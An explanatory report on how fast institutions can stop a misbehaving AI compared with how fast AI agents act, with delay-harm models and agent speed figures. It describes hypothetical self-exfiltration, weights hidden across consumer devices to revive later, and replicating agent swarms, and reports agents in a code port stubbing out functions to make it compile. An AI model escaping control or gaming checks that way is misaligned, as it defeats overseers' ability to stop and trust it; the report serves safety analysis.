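# How fast human institutions can stop an AI system, compared with how fast AI agents act

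## Response time and why it is compared with AI speed

The response time to a misbehaving AI system is the time from the first sign of trouble to the moment a countermeasure takes effect. It matters because a countermeasure can work as intended and still come too late. For example, a company may be able to cut off a model on its own servers, and a court may be able to order it to do so, but neither action would stop copies that the model had already made of itself on machines the company does not control.

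A lever is any means by which people can stop, slow or contain an AI system, such as a company shutdown, a court order or a power cut. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot's mistakes usually cause harm through a reader who believes them, so the reader has a chance to catch them first. An agent that runs code or sends payments acts before anyone can catch a mistake, unless someone builds in a pause.

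AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) compares the problem with stopping a car. The car travels some distance while the driver reacts and some more while the brakes work, and even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. The argument is that faster events leave people less time to notice a problem while it is small, or to understand it before they choose what to do. One objection listed on the same page is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. So it would be wrong to assume that human response speed stays fixed as AI gets faster. Machines can take over more of the work for some levers than for others.

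### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. This is close to the definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), but other definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also includes being unable to return a system to an earlier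 safe state.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control clear enough to act on, although California's Senate Bill 53 already counts it among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, in severity and in time, and notes that a chatbot getting around a single guardrail is technically an example.

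The differing definitions matter less for timing than one might expect. The time available to stop a system starts roughly when it meets a broad definition and ends when it meets the strict one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the important measure is how long the system takes to get from one to the other. Experts surveyed in that report disagree about whether any system will ever meet the strict definition. Some find such scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough to deserve attention.

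### Detection, decision and execution

Response time has three parts, and a stolen bank card shows them well. The times in this example are invented.

At noon a thief buys a phone with somebody else's card number. The clock starts there, with the first harmful act, although nobody at the bank knows yet that anything has happened. At 12:40 the owner sees a strange charge on her banking app and rings the bank. Those forty minutes are the detection time, which runs from the first harmful act until someone able to respond recognizes what is happening. The clerk asks the security questions, looks at the charge and at 12:52 orders a freeze. Those twelve minutes are the decision time, from recognition until a person or body with authority orders action. At 12:53 the block reaches the payment network and shops begin to refuse the card. That last minute is the execution time, from the order until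 it takes effect. So:

response time = detection time + decision time + execution time = 40 + 12 + 1 = 53 minutes.

A bank that spent heavily to make the freeze instantaneous would save only one minute, and even an instant freeze would not recover the phone. The bank would save more time by messaging the owner at every purchase, which cuts detection time, or by letting software block suspicious charges without a clerk, which removes nearly all of the decision time. Such software is an automatic trigger, a rule by which a machine halts a process without waiting for a person. It will sometimes refuse an honest customer.

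Detection time ends only when someone able to respond understands the problem. With an AI system, a warning in a log that nobody reads does not end it, and neither does the suspicion of an outside researcher who cannot reach anyone at the company.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the work somewhat differently, into detection, verification, response and recovery, in line with standard US guidance for computer-security incidents. Verification means confirming that the alarm is real. In the three-part division, it falls mostly into decision time, because it happens after someone has noticed the likely problem but before anyone has ordered a response. It may also take the longest where the stakes are highest. Gruetzemacher calls for extremely high confidence and authorization at the highest political level for the most drastic measures, such as a widespread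 shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, and adds that such confidence may not come quickly. Gruetzemacher also says that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

Gruetzemacher also separates containment, which stops the incident, from threat neutralization, which eliminates the system that caused it. Response time as measured here ends with containment. If people relax containment before they have neutralized the system, they have to contain it again, and the measurement restarts.

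### Hours, weeks and years

Nobody can say how long people would have to respond, so it makes sense to test each lever against more than one speed. The hours, weeks and years scenarios are named for how long a loss of control takes to become irreversible after the first harmful act. They are working assumptions with no probabilities attached.

Cases from Gruetzemacher's classification suggest what each scenario might look like. An hours scenario could be a "cascade event", a feedback loop among loosely connected AI systems that outpaces human oversight without any of them aiming to, like a flash crash on a stock exchange. It could also be the closing of the "self-exfiltration window", the short period when a capable system has escaped its operators but still depends on computers that people can identify. A weeks scenario might involve a swarm of fairly crude agents that replicate through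 cloud servers and consumer devices. Each agent would be easy to remove, but removing the whole swarm would be very hard. The years scenario includes "slow capture", in which one sector after another grows dependent on AI, people lose the skills to do without it, and oversight weakens. Gruetzemacher gives years as the duration of slow capture; the timescales for the other cases are rough guesses.

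A similar, better-known set of speeds comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. He called this transition a takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He wrote that in a fast takeoff "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome would depend on preparations people had already made.

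The hours scenario therefore corresponds to Bostrom's fast takeoff and the years scenario to his moderate takeoff, whatever the names suggest. The weeks scenario falls between his fast and moderate takeoffs, and his slow takeoff is longer than all three scenarios.

The comparison is limited because Bostrom's timescale measures growth in capability, while the scenarios measure the progress of harm. During a takeoff that lasts for decades, an agent no more capable than a decent programmer might spread copies of itself in an afternoon. Capabilities might also increase sharply within days inside a laboratory and do no harm until much later. If a fast takeoff and a harmful system did coincide, the response would be harder still, because the system would have become more capable between its detection and the time the order took effect.

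Bostrom's reasons for expecting speed fit into one equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, first because people would invest more money and talent, and then because the system would do most of the improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to fall, or at least not to rise much. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he could not rule out a slow one.

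The guide's author did not think the argument held, and considered its most controversial step to be the claim that a high ratio of effort to difficulty leads to explosive growth. The discussion below the guide includes a further objection, that the easy gains in Bostrom's examples, such as letting a machine read the whole internet, would probably be used up before machines reached human level. Current practice supports that objection, since developers now train models on vast amounts of internet text from the start.

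The dispute over how fast AI will advance is still open. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, describes three camps. The first expects continuous progress with visible effects at each stage. The second expects AI that automates AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory where outsiders would see little of it. The third expects persistent bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory.

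*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simple model of discovery to argue a version of the bottleneck case. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon succeeds, and superior intelligence gives only a 1.8-fold speedup. Intelligence gives a large advantage when there are many hypotheses and noisy evidence, but in the physical world those cases require experiments, which take time. This weakens the case for a fast takeoff, in which a machine must invent new physical technology in a few days, much more than the case for the hours scenario, in which it needs only stolen passwords and rented servers.

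Forecasters who build numerical models have not settled how fast an AI takeoff would be either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that its model now includes the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect, which lowers the chance of very fast takeoffs. One of its forecasters then adjusts the results by hand. He sets a minimum of six months for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to allow for unknown bottlenecks, and a maximum of two, five or ten years for many of the others, because AI may also speed up hardware production.

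*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, reports the sceptics' argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. Whether that time is enough also depends on how long institutions take to do so.

### What makes a step irreversible

A step is irreversible when people can no longer use their remaining controls to undo it without unbearable losses. Three kinds of event can make a step irreversible: the AI system is copied outside the developer's reach, people lose access, or infrastructure is destroyed.

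Anyone with suitable computers and a model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, can run a copy of the model. If every copy is on the developer's machines, the developer can stop them all. A copy at a known cloud company can still be recovered, but a second firm has to act, perhaps in another country. Copies in unknown places may be impossible to recover. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and revive the system once people become less vigilant. He concedes that the computing load and delays might be too great. This hypothetical example shows why switching off every known machine might not be enough.

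The people with authority over a system lose access when they no longer hold working passwords, keys or administrator rights. They can also lose it more slowly, when hospitals or power companies become unable to run without the system and nobody dares to use the off switch, even though it still works.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disrupted infrastructure alone, even if the AI system doesn't end up in charge of anything. After a long failure of power or communications, nobody may be in control, and any levers for stopping an AI system that depend on power or communications would also stop working. Using a lever can itself cause this kind of damage. Gruetzemacher expects that the widest infrastructure shutdowns would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

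Delaying the point of no return gives institutions more time to respond, even if they respond no faster. Gruetzemacher's recommendations include fitting energy infrastructure with physical rapid-shutdown controls that only people can operate, so that recovery would be very expensive in cases where it would otherwise have been impossible.

### The levers and their records

This report compares several ways to stop an AI system: a company halting or withdrawing its own system, government agency orders, legislation, court orders, cutting off electricity and networks, and military action. For several of these, standing authority, which is permission given in advance to act in a defined emergency, can shorten the time needed to decide, and an automatic trigger can remove it. For each method, the useful facts are the fastest recorded time, the usual time and the step that took longest.

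Few AI incidents have left as full a record as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, so most of the recorded times come from other kinds of emergency. A single time can mislead, because even near-identical emergencies can run at very different speeds. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission tested how quickly criminals use stolen data. Its researchers invented 100 consumers with realistic names, addresses and payment details, and posted the data twice on a site where criminals share stolen credentials, according to Military Consumer, a US government website. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *It Only Takes Minutes for a Thief to Use Your Data* reports that the first attempt at misuse came an hour and a half after the April posting, but nine minutes after the one in May. CyberScoop suggests that the May data was misused sooner because a Twitter bot that looked for such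 leaks had noticed it.

Records of response times overrepresent cases in which someone noticed the trouble, acted on it and wrote it down. The averages come out too short because they leave out the detection time for intrusions that nobody notices and the execution time when an official hesitates until the trouble has passed. Many records also measure from the order or the public announcement, which leaves out detection time.

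Past response times can also make institutions look slower than they are. A court that took four months over a case may have had no reason to hurry, and might have decided it in a day if lives had been at stake. The usual time is therefore a poor guide to what an institution can do in an emergency. The fastest time is a better guide, provided that the people involved were hurrying. If even that time is longer than a scenario allows, the lever is probably too slow, because gaps in the record mostly make levers look faster than they are. A fastest time that fits within the scenario is much weaker evidence that the lever is fast enough, since it may have depended on an alert official and considerable luck.

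## Models of how delay turns into harm

An hour's delay can add almost no harm or allow nearly all of it, depending on how the harm develops. The harm may grow by the same amount every hour, it may double at regular intervals, or there may be a deadline after which any response is useless. Each pattern has a simple model, and the examples below use invented numbers.

### Harm that grows steadily

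Suppose an AI agent at an insurance company starts emailing customers' medical records to the wrong people, at 200 records an hour. The harm is the rate multiplied by the response time, so a three-hour response exposes 600 people and a six-hour response exposes 1,200. Each hour the company cuts from detecting the problem, deciding how to respond or carrying out the decision spares 200 people.

In a linear model, harm grows in proportion to the delay. This model applies when something other than the agent's own success determines how fast the agent does harm, such as a cap on how many emails one account can send.

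### Harm that doubles

A program that copies itself to a second computer can then spread from two computers, and later from four. If L is the response time and d is the doubling time, then by the time the countermeasure takes effect the process has grown by

growth factor = 2^(L/d).

A process with a constant doubling time grows during the response by a factor of 2^(response time / doubling time). If it doubles every day, it grows by about 1% during a 30-minute response (2^(1/48) ≈ 1.01), doubles during a one-day response, and grows by a factor of 16,384 (2^14) during a 14-day response.

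Whether thirty minutes is fast depends on the doubling time. Some computer worms have doubled within minutes or seconds, and a process that doubles every ten minutes grows eightfold in half an hour. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so a process that doubles every day grows 16,384-fold in 14 days, while one that doubles every 12 hours grows about 268 million-fold. If responders can't stop the daily-doubling process but can slow it to doubling every two days, it grows 128-fold over the same 14 days.

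If responders delete 99% of the copies and the rest keep spreading at the same rate, the population returns to its previous size after about 6.6 doublings, which takes less than a week at one doubling a day.

### What happens when hardware or targets run out

No process doubles forever. A worm eventually runs out of vulnerable computers, and a fraudster runs out of people to cheat. The number of copies of an AI model is limited by hardware, and the amount needed differs greatly between models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds energy, communication and maintenance as further limits. It also warns that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, because useful work may depend on permissions and local information.

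The usual model for growth under a limit is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If the available machines could hold K times the starting population, then

growth factor = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−L/d)).

At first this is almost the same as plain doubling. Later, more of the program's attempts to spread land on machines it already occupies, and the curve flattens out at K. The table uses a doubling time of one day and a limit of 10,000 times the starting size.

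| Response time | Growth without a limit | Growth with a limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 day | 2 | 2 |
| 7 days | 128 | 126 |
| 14 days | 16,384 | 6,210 |
| 21 days | 2,097,152 | 9,953 |
| 28 days | 268,435,456 | 10,000 |

Delaying the response from day 7 to day 14 multiplies the number of occupied machines by almost 50, while delaying it from day 21 to day 28 adds about half a percent. So the limit doesn't help people who respond early, and it makes further delay seem unimportant to people who are already late.

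Further delay still adds harm after the spread has stopped if the occupied machines go on doing damage. The steady-growth model then applies again, at a much higher rate than at the start. The limit on the spread can also rise, for example if the agents earn or steal enough money to rent more computers.

### A deadline after which response is useless

In the threshold model, delay does little harm until some event makes the response pointless, such as an AI system's weights reaching a computer that nobody can trace. The hours, weeks and years scenarios all use this model, with different deadlines.

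An institution's median response time can be a bad guide to what matters here, the chance that it responds before the deadline. A company with a median of two hours might finish within four hours seven times out of ten, but need more than a day the other three times because nobody with authority answers the phone. A second company might always take between four and seven hours, with a median of five. If the deadline is eight hours, the first company fails three times in ten and the second never fails. If the deadline is three hours, the second company always fails, while the first has at least an even chance of meeting it.

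In the threshold model, an hour saved in any step counts the same, but shortening the longest step usually helps most because it has the most hours to cut. Suppose detection takes 10 hours, decision 3 and execution 1, for a total of 14 hours against a deadline of 12. Making execution instantaneous would cut the total to 13 hours, and halving the decision time would cut it to 12.5, so neither change alone is enough. Halving the detection time would cut it to 9. The longest step is often also the least predictable, and then shortening it prevents some of the very late responses that a median hides. Sometimes the longest step can't be shortened much, for instance when a court has to hear both sides, and the time has to be saved in other steps.

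Real thresholds may be less sharp than this. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a boundary at which a set of safeguards stops being adequate, but they don't quantify it, and they note that reliability may decline gradually.

A doubling process can also become more likely to cross a threshold each day. Suppose each copy of a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up somewhere untraceable. If there is one copy at the start and the number doubles daily, there are 128 copies after a week, and the chance that at least one is untraceable is about 1.3%. After two weeks there are 16,384 copies and the chance is about 81%. Someone who looked only at the first week would probably conclude that there was plenty of time.

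### The argument that speed alone removes control

These models treat response time as fixed and ask what it costs. A more general argument holds that AI could make events so fast that no human response time would be short enough. AI Impacts sets it out in four steps:

1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
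3. Events could become so fast that people have practically no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

AI Impacts also compares the problem with the video game Tetris, in which the pieces fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the game is lost. The delay models leave out this decline in the quality of decisions. People under time pressure respond late and choose badly, and they may shut down the wrong system or leave running the one that should be stopped.

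"Speed" can mean several things here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, or new AI systems may follow one another faster than earlier technologies did. AI may also speed up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons, or the changes technology brings to society. The growth and deadline models deal mainly with how fast AI systems act. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the pace of new systems. They compare the time between important changes to a deployed system with the time people need to assess each change and adapt the safeguards. If changes come faster than people can do this, they may still be assessing a version that is already out of date. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this need not end in failure, because existing restrictions may cover the change, or the developer may postpone it.

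AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. The argument would also justify worry about many technologies, so it may be poor at identifying the dangerous ones. Deliberate steering may also have little to do with whether civilizations survive. This last objection is a reasonable challenge to the fourth step as a claim about the long-term future, but it has little force against the narrower worry about a misbehaving agent, because someone or something has to stop that agent.

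### The reply that the world slows AI down

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI methods may improve very quickly, but they argue that a new method affects the world only after someone has built a product from it, people have learned to use the product, and organizations have changed to take advantage of it. Each of these stages has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

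Some of the limits are physical. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around them. Other limits come from the harm mistakes can do. The program AlphaZero learned to play board games in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because a car can't crash millions of times to learn. Computing power and money also limit the development of new methods. Relying on people adds delay too, because much of an organization's knowledge isn't written down, and new medicines and economic policies have to be tested on people.

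Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human slowness doesn't matter in most work. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part while people keep control of the whole system. In terms of the delay models, they expect harm to grow slowly in most areas and machines to respond quickly enough in the rest.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest users of AI set the pace, not cautious ones such as hospitals and courts. The boldest include the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and can use a new model for AI research immediately. The paper concedes that factories and robots are harder to change, but rejects the idea that learning from the real world must take decades, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It also argues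 that gradual progress can still be dangerous.

The two sides even disagree about how fast people have adopted AI so far. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many such figures include mundane uses like transcribing notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are too old to settle how fast adoption is today, but they show that measured adoption depends heavily on what counts as use.

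### Where the two sides really differ

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that AI may take a very long time to take over every job, because the most cautious employers will delay adopting it. The first disastrous use of AI could come much sooner, especially if it is illegal, since criminals don't wait for regulators or reluctant customers.

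Narayanan and Kapoor have since made the same distinction. In May 2026 they replied in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI and jobs but not their view of the dangers. They explain that their case about jobs rests on slow adoption, while their case about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". An agent that spreads with stolen passwords doesn't need to either. The bottleneck reply is therefore much stronger in the years scenario, where harm comes through institutions that gradually hand over their work, than in the hours scenario.

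The argument from speed, that people could lose control within hours, holds only if some harmful process has no slow step and defenders can't automate their response well enough to keep up. The reply holds only if there is a slow step that AI can't remove or automatic defences work. Cotra doubts that people can count on automatic defences, because AI systems that share the same bad goals might cooperate instead of policing one another. Narayanan thinks defenders can keep their advantage if they first build defences against weak systems. He assumes every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and he doesn't want safety to depend on that being difficult.

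Some of this can be tested. Narayanan points to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US military research agency DARPA that ended in 2016. Automated systems attacked and defended one another, so the defences had to work in seconds, whereas human teams take days or weeks. He would like similar contests to be held regularly, and says that if the balance shifts towards attackers as AI improves, that would be a reason to consider slowing AI development.

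Other evidence bears on the slower scenarios. Narayanan would see it as evidence against his view if AI systems trained on games and simulations did well at open-ended real-world tasks. He would also change his mind substantially if AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and handle large sums of money. Narayanan and Kapoor say the adoption rate of new AI applications is a key figure to watch, because very rapid adoption could leave regulators no time to act.

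In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* forecasters that AI able to do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. The forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to hold it back. A self-improving system that kept advancing without such feedback would be strong evidence against their view, and they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

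## Measurements of how fast AI agents work compared with people

Whether a harmful process can outrun its bottlenecks depends partly on how fast agents work now. Published figures are easy to misread because they measure four different things. Token speed is how quickly a model produces text. Wall-clock time is the elapsed time a task takes, whether a person or an AI does it. Parallelism is running many copies of a model at once. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

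A high speed on one measure is weak evidence of a high speed on the others. An agent that writes forty times as fast as a typist can still take an afternoon to finish a job if it has to wait for a slow program to run after every change.

### Token speed

Language models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model first processes all its input together, which causes most of the wait before a reply begins, and then writes its output one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect at least 35 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a public benchmark, compares chips at a fixed 30 tokens per second per user. At 35 tokens per second, a model writes about 1,600 words a minute, roughly forty times as fast as an ordinary typist.

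These are service targets, and an operator can go faster by serving fewer users. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of a 72-chip Nvidia rack, adding users raises total output until there are about 870 simultaneous users, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back. After that, extra users only slow everyone down. Agents often have much longer inputs, such as files and records of their earlier steps. With 25,000 tokens of input, total output stops rising at about 130 users.

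### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes half of the tasks that take people two hours has a time horizon of two hours. The calculation doesn't include the model's own working time, so it might finish a two-hour task in five minutes or in five hours.

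The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, which is more than three working days for a skilled person.

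The long time horizons are less certain than the short ones, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. For the longest tasks in the November update, METR relied on estimates of how long people would need.

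A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks used to measure this are mostly software tasks. Such a model might succeed in about half its attempts to break into a company's network if the job would take a skilled person three days, but METR's tasks don't test this directly.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did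 worse than people.

Results are similar for office work. In a November 2026 test included in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Newsroom America offers a likely explanation for the gap. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. This works well where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and badly where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

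Many harmful tasks are similarly easy to check, such as whether a stolen password works or a payment arrives. Keeping a campaign going for months against people trying to stop it takes much more judgment, so current agents are probably better suited to the early steps of an hours scenario than to deliberately running a years scenario.

### People working with AI

Another kind of trial measures whether people finish sooner with AI help. The best known, METR's 2025 trial, is now dated. It found that 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use the AI tools of the time.

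In METR's February 2026 follow-up, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. The trial probably understated the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept tasks out of the trial if they expected to want AI for them.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found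 most informative.

The doubling is much smaller than the fortyfold difference in writing speed between agents and people, perhaps because the company's agents still wait for people to choose projects and review results. An unsupervised agent wouldn't wait, so these trials probably understate how fast one could act.

### A software port in 11 days

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had closely supervised copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the new version passed every test on all six supported platforms 11 days after the work began. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

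Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. No team did the port by hand for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. If he is right, the port took about 1/33 of the wall-clock time the engineers would have needed.

The conditions were unusually good for agents. Bun already had a test suite, with about a million checks, that didn't depend on the language being replaced. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any code was written, tried the method on three files, and then watched the work for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

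About two minutes into the main run, the agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved changes. Later, when asked to make the code compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. A single slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. The finished port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed.

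According to the project's log, the agents committed more than 750,000 lines within nine hours on 4 May, but none of that code worked yet. They spent most of the next ten days getting it to compile and pass the tests. Sumner had two other copies of Claude look for faults in each piece of work and another apply the corrections, so much of the agents' effort went into checking.

The agents produced 690 million output tokens in 11 days, or about 726 per second. If 64 agents ran throughout, each averaged about 11 tokens per second, a third of the speed that Epoch AI assumes users expect. Reading, waiting for tests and recovering from crashes take time but produce little text.

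### An attack on a signature scheme in 60 hours

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

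The case is evidence that an agent can find in days something that specialists have missed. That matters for defenders, who may have expected a system with no known weaknesses to stay that way for years. Comparing two years with 60 hours isn't a fair measure of relative speed, because the reviewers presumably had other work and nobody recorded their hours.

### How many agents could run at once

One measure of parallelism is how many agents a set of chips can serve at an acceptable speed. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *All articles*, replays recorded sessions of real coding agents, adding more until the system misses its targets for output speed or for the wait before the first token. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system did far better than the older H200 when running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With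 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the figures as 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200.

At that rate, 1,000 agents need about 18 GB300 chips, a quarter of one rack, or more than 700 H200s. The GB300 system can run about 61,400 agents per megawatt, so 1,000 agents would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes. That would be hard to spot in a data center's electricity use. The largest closed models may need more hardware per agent.

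Epoch AI estimated how fast all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could run a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with short inputs, but only 500 million with the very long inputs typical of some agents. At 35 tokens per second per agent, 500 million is enough for about 14 million agents writing without a break. The chips could probably support more, because agents pause often.

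Capacity has grown quickly since then. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At that rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. Raw computing capacity rose only 2.6-fold over the same period. The estimate for agents is higher because it uses an index that also counts a chip's memory and its communication with other chips, which often limit how fast a model can write (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

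Epoch AI has separately forecast the number of agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, and work out how many chips manufacturers could build with it and how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using today's most capable models, on memory shipped through 2027. Agents using cheaper open models could number in the billions. Slow data center construction could delay this.

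These totals are what the world's chips could do if they did nothing else. Most chips already have paying users, and Epoch AI found signs that demand was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold. An agent that escaped its operators would get only the computers it could rent or steal, but a tiny share of the total would be enough to run a thousand copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converted computing power into "human-equivalent" workers, but counted only tasks that AI could already do. Its estimate therefore doesn't show that an agent can do all of a human worker's job.

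### What a thousand agents could do in a day

This example uses invented numbers to combine token speed, parallelism and time horizons. Suppose an agent takes one hour to do a task that takes a person an eight-hour day. If it runs around the clock, it completes 24 such tasks a day. A thousand copies then do up to 24,000 human workdays' worth of tasks each day, which is close to a century of work for one person.

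Some of those attempts will fail. If the agent's time horizon is eight hours, half of them will, which leaves 12,000 workdays. Copies may also repeat one another's work. Coordination can reduce this, and about 1,200 agents coordinated in the July 2026 incident. If a quarter of the successful work is still duplicated, 9,000 workdays remain.

This figure assumes that the tasks are independent. In a single large project, some steps have to wait for others, and extra copies can't speed those up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If s is the share of the work that must be done in order and N is the number of copies, then

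speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

With 1,000 copies and s = 1%, the speedup over one copy is 1 / (0.01 + 0.00099), so the project finishes about 91 times as fast. After the discounts for failure and duplication, one copy does 9 workdays of work a day, so the 1,000 copies together do about 820.

| Share of work that must be done in order | Speedup from 1,000 copies | Human workdays done per day |
|---|---|---|
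| None | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 91 | 820 |
| 5% | 20 | 180 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 |

If even 5% of the work must be done in order, no number of agents could finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent. The table also assumes that agents do the steps that must be done in order at their usual speed. Steps that depend on a person's approval or a laboratory experiment would take longer.

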